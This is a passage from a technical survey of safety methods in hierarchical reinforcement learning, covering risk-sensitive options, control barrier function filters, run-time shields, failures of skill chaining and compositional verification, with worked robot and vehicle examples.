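In a follow-up, Jain and Precup, in *Safe Hierarchical Policy Optimization using Constrained Return Variance in Options*, penalize the variance of the total return from the starting state. They prove that this variance obeys a Bellman equation of its own:

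$$\sigma(s,o,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2 + \gamma^2\,\sigma(s',o',a')\big]$$

The variance is thus a discounted sum of squared errors over the whole trajectory, and the original method penalized only the first term. For the robot three moves from the frozen state, the first term is zero, but the full sum is $0.99^4 \times 225 \approx 216$.

The new objective, $Q - \psi\sigma$, now affects all three parts of the hierarchy. Workers prefer actions with less variable consequences, an option becomes more likely to stop where its variance is above the average for the available options, and the manager weighs variance when it chooses. Jain and Precup thus gave up the assumption that the manager can choose options by reward alone. In the earlier example, the manager would compare 0 with 9 and send the robot through the corridor.

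They reported less variable returns in Four Rooms and on simulated robots, including a running cheetah and a four-legged "ant". The robot results show the spread across ten separately trained agents, which measures how reproducible the training is more than how much one trained agent varies from episode to episode. Despite the word "constrained" in the paper's title, the method is still a penalty, and it does not penalize harm that happens predictably.

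Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, do impose a limit. Their agent trains in a simulator whose properties, such as friction or the mass of the robot's torso, are uncertain. It minimizes the expected loss $C$ of a whole trajectory while keeping the CVaR over the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of outcomes below a tolerance $\zeta$. They rewrite this constraint as

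$$v + \frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C - v)\big] \le \zeta$$

where $v$ is a threshold that the algorithm learns along with the policies. The state includes an extra number that starts at $v$ and falls as losses accumulate, by the same rule that COBeTS uses for its remaining budget. If the total loss exceeds $v$, the agent pays an extra charge at the end of the episode, equal to the excess times $\lambda/\epsilon$, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. With $v = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, an undiscounted loss of 13 incurs a charge of 30. The charge enters the gradients of the workers, the stopping rules and the manager, and all of them can observe how much loss has already built up.

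Hiraoka and colleagues tested the method, Option Critic with CVaR Constraint (OC3), on three simulated robots with 36 training runs per setting. They set $\zeta$ to the best CVaR that any baseline had achieved, and OC3's average CVaR was below that value in every environment. OC3 also did better on average than options trained only for the worst case. On the cheetah, it learned one option for running and another for steadying the body. The manager used the steadying option mainly when the simulator's properties were unusual, so part of the protection came from the choice of option.

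The loss in these tests is the negative of the reward, so a bad outcome may be a slow run rather than a fall. The derivation also assumes that the uncertain properties are independent from one state to the next, which is not true of a torso's mass.

### Safe skills from data, start sets and hard constraints

Other methods learn skills first and then train a manager on them. *SAFER* (2022) extracts skills from recorded data and uses a learned safety variable to favor those that are both safe and useful. According to the paper, skills extracted without regard to safety can make unsafe behavior more likely in a new task. *SLIM* (2024) trains skills for robotic manipulation and measures the share of visited states that are safe when the robot runs skills at random. It matched the safest baseline and covered a wider range of behavior. However, a trained manager does not pick skills at random,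 and may choose the ones that lead to unsafe states if they earn more reward.

*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) addresses this by training the policy that selects skills. A learned predictor estimates each skill's risk and keeps adapting to new experience, and a decoder turns the chosen skill into a fixed-length sequence of actions. The safety training thus applies to the manager's choice. The option shield by Ascari and colleagues also applies at this level, and they leave learning safe options to future work.

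A designer can also build safety into the parts of an option that the Safe Option-Critic does not modify. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) describes its method as an option for the task that may start only in risk-free states and stops in any state that violates a constraint. Such a stopping rule can end a violation, but to prevent one it must trigger some distance before the danger.

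Hard constraints on the worker's policy are stricter than any of these penalties. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sparse-Reward Search in Commutative Algebra* (2026) adds such a constraint to the definition of an option, alongside its policy and stopping rule. The constraint serves a mathematical purpose. One option must keep a quantity called the diameter from moving in the wrong direction, and the next must keep it above a set level. For robots and vehicles, *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) trains each skill under control barrier constraints with respect to neighboring agents. It proves that a skill is safe while it runs if the constraints hold throughout.

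## Safety filters on the worker's actions

The usual way to enforce a constraint at every time step is an action filter, which replaces each unsafe command from the worker with the closest safe one. The manager chooses waypoints or skills as before.

### Finding the closest safe action

A linear safety layer assumes that the next value of a safety signal depends linearly on the action. If the worker proposes $a_w$, the layer executes the solution of

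$$\min_a\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a-a_w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(s)+w(s)^\top a\le C$$

Here $c(s)$ is the signal's current value, $w(s)$ describes how strongly the action changes it, and $C$ is the limit. With only one constraint, the solution is

$$a^*=a_w-\lambda^* w(s),\qquad \lambda^*=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{c(s)+w(s)^\top a_w-C}{w(s)^\top w(s)}\Big)$$

Suppose the signal is the delivery robot's position along a corridor, and the stairs begin at 2 m. The robot is at 1.95 m, and its worker proposes 0.8 m/s for the next 0.1 seconds, which would take it to 2.03 m. With $w=0.1$, the formula gives $\lambda^*=0.03/0.01=3$, so the executed speed is $0.8-3\times0.1=0.5$ m/s, and the robot ends the step at 2 m.

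One step earlier, at 1.87 m, the layer allowed the full 0.8 m/s because that step ended safely at 1.95 m. A layer that looks one step ahead therefore works only if the robot can stop almost instantly. The layer also needs a signal that changes smoothly with the action. A cost of 1 on the stairs and 0 elsewhere has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so $w(s)$ would not indicate that the robot was approaching the edge.

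A control barrier function makes the robot slow down earlier. It is a function $b(s)$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a system that moves according to $\dot{s}=f(s)+G(s)a$, the filter solves

$$\min_a\ \lVert a-a_w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b(s)^\top\big(f(s)+G(s)a\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(b(s)\big)$$

The left side of the constraint is the rate at which $b$ changes. The function $\alpha$ increases with $b$ and is zero at the boundary, so the closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. According to a theorem that Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) use in *HMARL-CBF*, a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it if the controller always meets this condition and its output does not jump. (The title is short for hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning with control barrier functions.)

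For the robot, let $b$ be the distance to the stairs in meters, let the action $a$ be its speed toward them in m/s, and let $\alpha(b)=0.5b$. The condition becomes $a\le0.5b$. At 2 m, the speed limit is 1 m/s, so the filter leaves a proposed speed of 0.8 m/s unchanged. It cuts the same proposal to 0.5 m/s at 1 m and to 0.1 m/s at 0.2 m.

If the worker controls acceleration instead of speed, the action doesn't appear in the rate of change of $b$, so the designer applies the rule twice. The first application requires the speed $v$ to stay below $0.5b$. The second limits how fast the remaining margin, $0.5b-v$, may shrink. If the margin may shrink by at most its own size per second, the acceleration can be at most $(0.5b-v)-0.5v$. At 1 m from the stairs and 0.4 m/s, this limit is $-0.1$ m/s², so the robot must already be braking. At the same distance and 0.8 m/s, the robot would still be in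 the corridor, but its margin would be negative, so the theorem would not apply.

### When the guarantee covers every command

A filter can protect the robot whatever waypoint the manager picks. Suppose the robot starts in the safe set, every state in the set has at least one action that passes the filter, and every action that passes keeps the robot in the set. Then no sequence of waypoints can take the robot out of the set, even if the manager is untrained or the workers are still learning.

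The argument requires a correct model of everything that affects safety, including the brakes, the floor and the people in the corridor. If the real robot moves 10% faster than its model predicts, the linear layer in the example lets it go 5 mm past the edge.

The filter must also have a safe action in every state. A robot that can brake at no more than 0.5 m/s² needs 1.44 m to stop from 1.2 m/s, so no filter can stop it in time if it is moving at that speed 1 m from the stairs. The designer has to exclude such states from the safe set, so that the filter intervenes earlier. Constraints can also conflict. If a car must stay below 5 m/s to avoid the car in front and above 7 m/s to avoid the one behind, it can satisfy either constraint alone but not both.

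All workers must use the same safe set. Otherwise, the manager can switch workers in a state outside the new worker's safe set. A shared filter meets this requirement automatically.

Even then, the filter guarantees only that the robot stays out of unsafe states. It does not limit battery use over a whole delivery unless the state includes the remaining charge, and it does not ensure that the robot arrives.

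### Learned cost models

*Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller Roza, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) adds a safety layer that modifies the worker's actions. In simulation, the system kept the robot in a safe region with less loss of performance than a constrained policy without a hierarchy. A follow-up, *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller da Roza, Roscher and Günnemann, 2023), again applies the constraint at the lower level. The hierarchy kept its performance in scenarios where a flat policy's performance fell. Both comparisons are with flat policies, so they show an advantage of the whole design but not how much of it comes from the filter.

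Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez note that such a layer in a hierarchy looks only one step ahead, so it cannot effectively enforce constraints over long periods. They add that its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model that predicts the next step's cost, and that a neural network's reliability is hard to assess.

A test without a hierarchy supports the second concern. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested the kind of safety layer that Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2018. They learned the cost model from a million steps of random actions, then trained a policy with the layer on a task where a robot pushes a box past obstacles. The policy did no better than their own method in either reward or cost. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning an accurate cost function.

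In *Bresa* (2025), a trained neural network estimates the risk of each action in the low-level control loop. The network runs more often than the task policy, so it can intervene between that policy's decisions, but its protection depends on how accurate its risk estimates are.

### Barrier functions for cars

Ahmad and colleagues use a known vehicle model instead of a learned cost. Each car in their simulated traffic has a manager that chooses among five skills: cruising, speeding up, yielding, changing lanes left, and changing lanes right. At every time step, the worker solves a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Hard barrier constraints keep the car at a distance from other cars, road edges and tollbooths. The target speed and heading are soft constraints, which the car may violate with a penalty, so it keeps its distance when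 it cannot also speed up.

The safety theorem assumes that the program's barrier conditions hold throughout and does not show that the program always has a solution. The constraints also use a simple bicycle model of a car, while the simulator uses a full physics engine. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that robust barrier functions could account for such differences.

The cars reached their destinations in 97–99% of cases across five road layouts. The two baselines that constrain expected cost reached at most 34%, although they did not have the vehicle model or the hand-designed skills. Further tests changed one part of the system at a time. The table gives the share of cars that arrived:

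| Road layout | Full system | Random choice of skills | Road-edge constraints dropped at random | Skills without barrier functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 99% | 94% | 91% | 0% |
| Intersection | 97% | 86% | 80% | 14% |
| Roundabout | 99% | 68% | 60% | 0% |
| Bottleneck | 99% | 65% | 55% | 0% |
| Tollgate | 99% | 91% | 92% | 0% |

The barrier functions clearly matter, but the results with random skills are harder to interpret. A complete guarantee would prevent crashes under any manager. The arrival rate does not show whether crashes were prevented, because cars that crash and cars that get stuck both count as failing to arrive.

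When a test narrowed the lanes from 3.5 m to 3.25 m, the arrival rate at the intersection dropped from 97% to 90%. Some cars that tried to change lanes got stuck until they timed out, and others hit the edge of the road. These collisions show that the theorem's conditions did not always hold in the simulator.

The skills transferred fairly well to new managers. With skills trained at the intersection, the arrival rate was 96% in both the merging and roundabout layouts, compared with 99% for skills trained in those layouts.

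### Planners with safety constraints of their own

Some systems build the safety constraint into the planner that produces the worker's actions, so they need no separate filter. *A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives a learned manager nine such planners. Each plans acceleration and steering for a different target speed, from 0 to 9 m/s. The manager picks one every second. Its reward depends on progress, with a penalty if an episode ends early because of a collision or another failure.

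Li and colleagues state that the planners guarantee the safety of the whole system. Their results from 100 episodes on each of two maps contradict this:

| Choice of planner | Collisions, intersection | Finished within 50 s | Collisions, roundabout | Finished within 50 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 m/s | 7% | 24% | 5% | 17% |
| Always 9 m/s | 59% | 9% | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 36% | 17% | 32% | 28% |
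| Learned manager | 10% | 85% | 8% | 91% |

The vehicle follows the same bicycle model as the simulation, so an inaccurate model of the car probably doesn't explain the collisions. The other cars replay recorded traffic and cannot react to the vehicle, which may have raised all the collision rates but does not explain the differences between the rows. Li and colleagues say that a planner with a high target speed sacrifices safety to maintain that speed. The theoretical result they cite is about convergence to a locally optimal plan and does not guarantee that the plan avoids collisions. Most of the safety in this system came from a manager that had learned when to slow down.

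In the system by Yang and colleagues, the manager picks a target position for the robot. A trajectory optimizer looks for a smooth path that ends as close to the target as possible and keeps a set distance from every obstacle. The path may stop short of the target because the optimizer treats avoiding obstacles as a constraint and reaching the target only as an objective. A separate policy, trained in a space without obstacles, drives the robot along the path.

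The robot is safe if the optimizer finds a safe path and the robot stays on it. The optimizer assumes that obstacles do not move and that the robot can follow any sufficiently smooth path. The obstacle positions it receives are noisy, so the designer adds an extra margin around each obstacle.

After training, the robot violated the constraint for an average of zero time steps per episode in four of six box-pushing tasks, and at most 0.48 in the other two. It succeeded in 55–88% of episodes. The most successful baseline, Constrained Policy Optimization, succeeded in 2–83% of episodes and averaged between 5 and 42 time steps of violation per episode. During training, Yang and colleagues fixed the penalty weights in the optimizer to save time and encourage exploration, and the robot violated the constraint.

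Replacing the optimizer with a learned worker that had a Lagrange multiplier on cost raised the costs in three tasks from zero to 40.25, 24.16 and 6.75. This worker never learned to be safe even on its own short trips, so the manager had no safe worker to build on. Moving the constraint to the manager, with a worker that ignored obstacles, gave costs of 1.41 and 5.58 in two tasks, but the rewards were very low.

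However, the optimizer is slow. It takes 0.76 seconds to plan a path and replans every ten time steps, so a decision takes 0.083 seconds on average, compared with 0.00017 seconds for the baselines.

### A run-time shield for power grids

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) gives an example in which a safe action may not exist. A high-level policy proposes a change to the grid, such as disconnecting a line. A shield simulates the next step and rejects the change if it would overload any line. The lower level only performs this check, so the controller is only loosely hierarchical.

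Malik describes safety as guaranteed regardless of the policy's quality. With forced line outages on a small grid, the averages over 20 episodes of at most 200 steps were:

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line load (limit 1.0) | Rejected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Flat policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| High-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

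The shield helped the flat policy survive longer, but the average peak load still exceeded the limit by 14%. An outage can overload other lines before the controller acts, and perhaps no available action can then fix the overload within one step. The paper is also inconsistent about what replaces a rejected action. The main text describes a search for the closest safe action, but in the appendix the controller does nothing. Doing nothing may be unsafe on a grid that is already overloaded.

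The high-level policy rarely triggered the shield, so the shield probably contributed little to the policy's low peak load, but the stress test did not include this policy without the shield. On a larger grid, without forced outages, every controller survived all 200 steps. The flat policy without a shield had a peak load of 0.88, almost the same as the full system's 0.87.

### Effects on learning

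When the filter changes an action, the worker learns from the result of an action it did not choose. At 1 m from the stairs, the barrier filter reduces proposals of 0.6, 0.8 and 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s. All three lead to the same next position and reward, so the worker does not learn to stop proposing 2 m/s. If an engineer later removes the filter, the worker may drive down the stairs.

When a safety filter replaces the worker's proposed action, recording the executed action instead causes a problem for policy-gradient methods. These methods adjust the probabilities of actions that the policy sampled, and the policy did not sample the executed action. Methods that learn the value of each action can use the executed one, but they get no data on blocked actions, so they may overestimate those actions' value and keep proposing them.

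Ahmad and colleagues avoid the mismatch by making the filter part of the worker. The learned policy sets the parameters of the quadratic program, and the program's solution is the action. Training computes how the executed action depends on those parameters. In the corridor example, the executed speed is $\kappa b$, with $\kappa=0.5$, when the filter's constraint is active. Small changes in the proposed speed have no effect then, but a change in $\kappa$ changes the executed speed in proportion to $b$. A worker that sets $\kappa$ can therefore still learn how quickly to approach the stairs, and any positive $\kappa$ keeps the guarantee in the idealized model. The choice of parameters has a large effect. With fixed values at the edge of the permitted range, 52% of cars arrived in the merging layout and none in the other four.

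The filter also distorts what the manager learns. If the manager picks a waypoint across the stairwell, the robot stops at the edge and incurs no safety cost, just as it would if the waypoint were at the edge. Because the cost signal doesn't distinguish the two waypoints, the manager has to learn the difference from lost time or reward. Relabeling old subgoals to fit the worker's behavior, as Nachum and colleagues do, can hide even that difference, because it may replace the waypoint across the stairwell with one at the edge, where the robot stopped.

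Yang and colleagues treat the trajectory optimizer as part of the environment. A subgoal behind an obstacle is then a choice that leads to a certain position and reward, and the manager can train with an ordinary algorithm without a cost constraint. As with a fixed worker, this works best if the filter does not change.

Another remedy is to penalize the manager for commands that trigger the filter. In the hierarchy with a safety layer described by Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, the manager learns to maximize reward while minimizing the layer's interventions. This restores some of the information the manager loses when the filter keeps the safety cost at zero. But if the penalty is too high, the manager may avoid a narrow corridor that the robot could cross safely with a few corrections.

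A robot can also stay safe but never finish its task. If a waypoint lies directly behind a round pillar, a worker that drives straight toward it proposes no sideways motion. The filter removes the motion toward the pillar, and the robot stops. Training the manager to choose safe subgoals does not prevent this, because a subgoal behind an obstacle may itself be in a safe region, as *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* points out.

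A planner that looks further ahead can find a way around the pillar. On a real robot arm, Yang and colleagues' system pushed a box to its goal in eight of ten trials without a violation. The baseline was equally safe but never succeeded. Their system still sometimes failed because it got stuck near obstacles. Ahmad and colleagues give every skill a maximum duration, so a stuck car returns control to its manager, which can try another skill.

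Another approach changes the set of actions from which the worker chooses. Robohub describes one such method, ATACOM, which uses known equations for the robot's motion and constraints to construct a safe action space. The worker learns within that space, so no filter has to overwrite its choices. The method depends on those equations being correct, and a safe action space does not by itself give the worker a route around the pillar.

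## How individually safe workers add up to unsafe trajectories

A filter shared by all workers can keep the robot in one safe set however the manager combines them, but many hierarchies have no such filter. Their designers train and test each worker alone, and the manager then runs the workers in untested sequences. The robot can cause harm even if every worker passed its own test and the manager has no incentive to exploit the workers' weaknesses.

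### Four ways for safe workers to fail together

Small risks accumulate, as they did over the ten legs of the delivery. If a run uses fifty skills that are each 99% safe and fail independently, the whole run is safe with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 60.5%. Dependence between failures can lower this figure to 50%, if no two failures ever coincide, or raise it to 99%, if all fifty skills fail on the same rare foggy days. To make the run 95% safe with independent failures, the designer needs skills that are each about 99.9% safe. Confirming that figure for a single skill with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 test runs without a failure.

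A bad hand-off can cause an accident on the first change of worker. Suppose a car's first worker gives up control at 10 m/s with an obstacle 6 m ahead. This worker passes its test because it can brake at 10 m/s² and so could have stopped the car within 5 m. The next worker can brake at only 5 m/s². The stopping distance from a speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ is $v^2/2a$, so this worker needs $100/10 = 10$ m. It passed its test because every test run began with enough room. When the two workers run in sequence, the car hits the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s.

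Rapid switching can be dangerous even between two controllers that are each stable. Suppose two workers can each hold a drone above a marked point, and let $z=(x,y)$ be its horizontal offset from that point in meters. Under worker $i$, the offset changes at the rate $\dot z=A_i z$, with

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}-0.1 & 1\\ -2 & -0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.1 & 2\\ -1 & -0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

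Both matrices have eigenvalues $-0.1\pm i\sqrt2$. The real part is negative, so the drone spirals in to the point under either worker alone. If it starts within 1 m of the point, it never gets more than $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ m away, so both workers pass a test with obstacles 1.5 m away on every side.

The spirals are flattened, though, and in different directions. If the manager switches workers every 1.11 seconds (a quarter turn), the drone follows only the outward part of each spiral. Worker 1 takes it from $(1,0)$ to $(0,-1.27)$, and worker 2 tries to take it from there to $(-1.60,0)$, which is past the obstacle. Without obstacles, the distance would keep growing by 60% every two switches. This is an instance of the standard result, restated in *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021), that a switched system may be unstable even if all its subsystems are stable.

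Skills can also use up a shared resource. Suppose each of four flights uses 30% of a drone's battery, and the designer tests each flight on a full charge. Every test ends with 70% left. When the drone makes the flights one after another without recharging, it begins the fourth with 10% and loses power a third of the way through.

A shared limit on total cost can fail in the same way. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) gives an example with two time steps and a cost limit of 1. One skill incurs a cost of 1 at the first step only, and the other at the second step only. Each skill stays within the limit when used alone, but a manager that starts with the first and switches to the second incurs a total cost of 2.

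### Conditions for safe chaining

The first remedy is to require each worker to stop only in the next worker's start set, the states from which the designer has tested that worker. If the first worker begins in its own start set, it stays safe and stops in the second worker's start set, and the same holds for every later worker. For the car, the second worker's start set would contain only states with $v^2\le 10d$, where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, so the first worker could hand over at no more than 7.7 m/s when 6 m from the obstacle. For the drone, the start set would also specify a minimum charge.

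This condition requires workers to finish more precisely, which may take longer, and limits the manager to sequences in which each worker ends in states from which the next can start safely. The manager also cannot interrupt a worker halfway unless the designer has tested the next worker from the states in between. If the workers are safe only with some probability, the remaining risk still accumulates over the sequence.

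Partial overlap between one worker's stopping states and the next worker's valid starting states is not enough. If only half of the stopping states are valid starting states, the robot may stop in the other half every time. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) proposes that the sets should overlap, but warns against judging compatibility by comparing symbolic rules and calls for checks on the states themselves. Two sets of rules shared 77 conditions with no conflicts among them, yet prescribed different actions in 48.6% of new states.

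A common invariant safe set works like a shared filter. The manager can switch workers at any time, because each worker takes over inside the set and keeps the robot there. However, the set must suit the weakest worker. At 6 m from an obstacle, a car that can brake at 10 m/s² could safely travel at almost 11 m/s, but if it may have to switch to a worker that brakes at 5 m/s², it must already be below 7.7 m/s. A common set may also not exist. In the hovering drone example, neither worker is guaranteed to stay in the other's safe region, and no bounded region around the marked point is invariant under both.

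*AEROS* (2026) describes a robot architecture in which a central program checks every skill's actions against one set of rules on physical limits, collisions and resources, and blocks any that break them. According to the paper, this keeps the robot safe whichever module supplies the skill. As with other filters, this works only if every permitted state has a safe action, since blocking a command does not stop a car already moving at 10 m/s.

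Lin and Brown use a similar argument for skills learned from the preferences of many users, who have different goals but the same safety standards. Their manager can change skills at every step and trains only on the reward for the new task, because any mixture of skills that avoid unsafe actions also avoids them. In five of six simulated tasks, both versions of the method kept the cost of violations to at most 2% of that of an agent trained only on task reward. In the sixth, the figures were 7% for one version and 17% for the other. Lin and Brown also prove that the bound on violations grows as the skills become less optimal, so imperfect skills are one possible reason for the remaining cost.

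The condition on switching frequency is that each worker must keep control for a minimum time, called the dwell time. In the drone example, after $t$ seconds with one worker, the drone's distance from the marked point is at most $\sqrt2\,e^{-0.1t}$ times its distance when that worker took control. This factor falls below 1 after 3.47 seconds. If the manager waits at least that long between switches, the drone is no farther away at each switch than at the one before, and between switches it stays within 1.41 m. *Stability of Switched Linear Systems under Dwell Time Switching* (Dehghan, 2014) states the general result that a switched linear system is stable if every subsystem is stable and the system stays in each one for long enough.

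A minimum time between switches slows the manager's response to new dangers. If the minimum is 3.5 seconds, a manager that notices a danger one second after a switch has to wait another 2.5 seconds before changing workers. A looser rule sets a minimum only for the average time between switches, which permits an occasional quick switch, as *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) explains. The manager does not need to wait at all if the designer can find a common Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that shrinks under every worker. The set of states below any fixed value of that measure is then a common invariant set.

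However, dwell-time results do not apply directly to most subgoal-based hierarchies. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024) considers subsystems that all have the same resting point, but a manager moves that point when it issues a new waypoint. A dwell time also does not help with the battery, and it helps the car only if the first worker uses the extra time to slow down.

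Lin and Brown suggest making the manager keep each skill for longer when the limit is on total cost. If it keeps one skill for the whole episode, the total stays within the limit, but the manager can no longer combine skills. Letting it switch more often gives it more freedom but weakens the guarantee.

### Verifying workers separately

Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, turned the condition on stopping states into a method for training and verifying a hierarchy. Each worker $c$ has a set of entry states $I_c$, a set of exit states $F_c$ and a time limit $T_c$. It must meet the requirement

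$$\mathbb{P}\big(c \text{ reaches } F_c \text{ within } T_c \mid s\big)\ \ge\ p_c\qquad\text{for every } s\in I_c$$

For any two workers, the exit set of one must lie entirely inside or entirely outside the entry set of the other. The manager can then choose from the same next workers wherever in its exit set a worker stops.

This makes it possible to replace the full environment with a small high-level model. Each state of the model stands for all the real states from which the same workers can start. Choosing worker $c$ leads to the state that follows its exit with probability $p_c$, and otherwise to a failure state. The paper's main theorem says that the real system reaches the goal with at least the probability that the model predicts:

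$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{real}}(\text{goal})\ \ge\ \mathbb{P}_{\text{model}}(\text{goal})$$

For a fixed route, the prediction is the product of the workers' $p_c$. This resembles the calculation for fifty skills, but it does not assume that failures are independent, because each worker's requirement holds from every entry state, including the one where the previous worker stopped. The extended version, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023), proves the theorem this way, adding one worker at a time. If a wet floor makes several workers fail together, the state must include the floor's condition, and each $p_c$ must hold on wet floors as well as dry ones.

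The guarantee covers safety through its definition of success. In the main test, a labyrinth with lava in some rooms, an agent that touches lava fails the task, so the probability of reaching the goal is a lower bound on the probability of avoiding the lava. The bound may be loose, because a worker that runs out of time in a safe place also fails.

The training algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It finds a route and a set of requirements $p_c$ that satisfy the overall target, with the lowest possible sum of requirements. For five untrained workers in a row and a target of 95%, each needs $0.95^{1/5}$, or about 99%.
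2. It trains a worker whose measured success rate is below its requirement.
3. It measures that worker's success rate again and updates the model.
4. If the worker has used up its training budget, the algorithm no longer asks for a higher rate than the worker has achieved. It then looks for new requirements or another route.

In a gridworld version with 1,600 states, each action had a 10% chance of having a different action's effect. The algorithm first chose the shortest route, which needed four workers and led through the lava. The worker for the upper lava room needed a success rate of 97% but was stuck at 88% when its training budget ran out. The algorithm then switched to a route around the lava that used five other workers, and the overall success rate rose above 95%. The model's predictions closely matched the measured success rates throughout. Training took less than 2 million steps,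 compared with about 30 million for a single policy, although the single policy was not given the room boundaries.

Neary and colleagues repeated the test with an agent that saw only images of its surroundings. The lava worker reached 94% this time, and the model predicted an overall rate of 91%, four percentage points below the target. The algorithm therefore chose the route around the lava again.

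In another version, the agent rolled a ball through the labyrinth. The entry and exit sets required the ball to be within 0.5 m of a given point and moving no faster than 0.5 m/s. Without the speed limit, a worker could have delivered the ball to the right doorway too fast for the next worker to control, as in the example with the car. The hierarchy met its target after 450,000 steps, while a single policy had not met it after 13 million.

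Workers with fixed entry and exit sets are also reusable. Neary and colleagues built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and trained on them in turn. The second labyrinth needed only one new worker, and the fourth needed none. Before the agent had taken a step in the fourth labyrinth, the algorithm predicted that the agent would meet the target.

### How strong the guarantee is in practice

The theorem requires the success rate from the worst entry state, but the tests measured the average over randomly chosen entry states. Suppose a worker always succeeds from 98% of its entry states and always fails from the other 2%. A random test would give about 98%, but the correct value of $p_c$ is zero. If the previous worker always stops in the bad 2%, the sequence never succeeds. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their lower-bound estimates are rough, particularly in the continuous labyrinth.

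The number of tests also matters. Each labyrinth worker was run 300 times per estimate, and even 300 successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that its average success rate is at least 99%. That rate is just enough for each worker on a five-worker route, and fifty workers at that rate would again give an overall success rate of 60.5%.

A follow-up paper, *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), tested the approach on a real Warthog, a wheeled ground vehicle that had to drive around a building. Each worker had to finish within 1 m and 0.4 radians of its goal position and heading. The next worker could start within 3 m and 0.5 radians of that same position and heading, which left a margin for error.

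The first route had six workers and an overall success target of 95%. One worker was required to succeed 95% of the time but succeeded in only 90% of simulated runs. More training raised its rate to 100%. The published requirements for the six workers multiply to only about 90%, which is below the overall target. The measured rates after retraining multiply to 95.1%, but each is based on only 100 simulated runs. After the retraining, the robot completed the route consistently, with four runs shown on the real vehicle.

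When the researchers placed a barricade on the route, one worker's success rate fell to zero. The algorithm planned a route around the other side of the building, keeping two workers and training four new ones. The new sequence succeeded in all five runs in a detailed simulation but failed on the real robot, because one worker could never turn to the required heading. Neary and colleagues suspect that the simulation misrepresented how the robot turns on loose gravel.

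They fixed the problem by changing the headings at which this worker could start and finish, so that it no longer had to turn as sharply. This also changed the exit set of the worker before it and the entry set of the worker after it, so they retrained all three. The modular design let them leave the other workers unchanged, but the guarantee from the simulation had not held on the gravel.

Other methods replace test runs with mathematical certificates. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) learn a chain of neural-network policies and a proof that the chain meets its specification with the required probability. The specification is a graph of smaller tasks, each of which is to reach one region while avoiding another.

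A certificate of this type holds only for the dynamics it was computed for. *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses the case in which the dynamics change in a known part of the state space, such as when one stretch of road is covered in gravel. It calculates how much of each worker's guarantee still holds. A planner can then build a new route from the least affected workers, and the route's guarantee is the product of their remaining guarantees.

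### Robot skills tested alone and in sequence

*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison. Its workers are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. The manager is a separate agent that calls skills such as "move to" and "pick up" to do simulated household chores.

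The researchers first tested each skill alone, from the clean starting points in human demonstrations. The robot picked up objects in 28 of 29 tests, placed them inside something in 11 of 13, and reached its destination in 27 of 35. They then ran the same skills in sequence, each starting from wherever the previous one had stopped. Over thirty runs of ten chores, the robot completed an average of 19.5% of the planned steps.

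Accumulated failures explain only part of this drop. Together, the skills succeeded in 90 of 104 isolated tests, or 87%. If every step of a 12-step plan succeeded at that rate, and the first failure ended the run, the robot would complete 44% of the plan on average. The manager could also retry failed steps, which should have raised the figure. This calculation is rough, because the chores use the skills in different proportions and the two tests scored success differently, but it suggests that many skills failed because of the states they had to start from.

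In one variation, the manager accepted a "move to" step only if the target object was within the arm's reach, not just in the same area. This stricter check exposed 12 more cases in which the robot was not ready for the next skill, led to 25 more attempts to move closer, and fixed the task of turning on a radio. But in most failed hand-offs, the worker ran out of time before reaching a suitable state, so a stricter check could not help. Rui and colleagues conclude that the skills probably need training on the untidy states that other skills leave behind.

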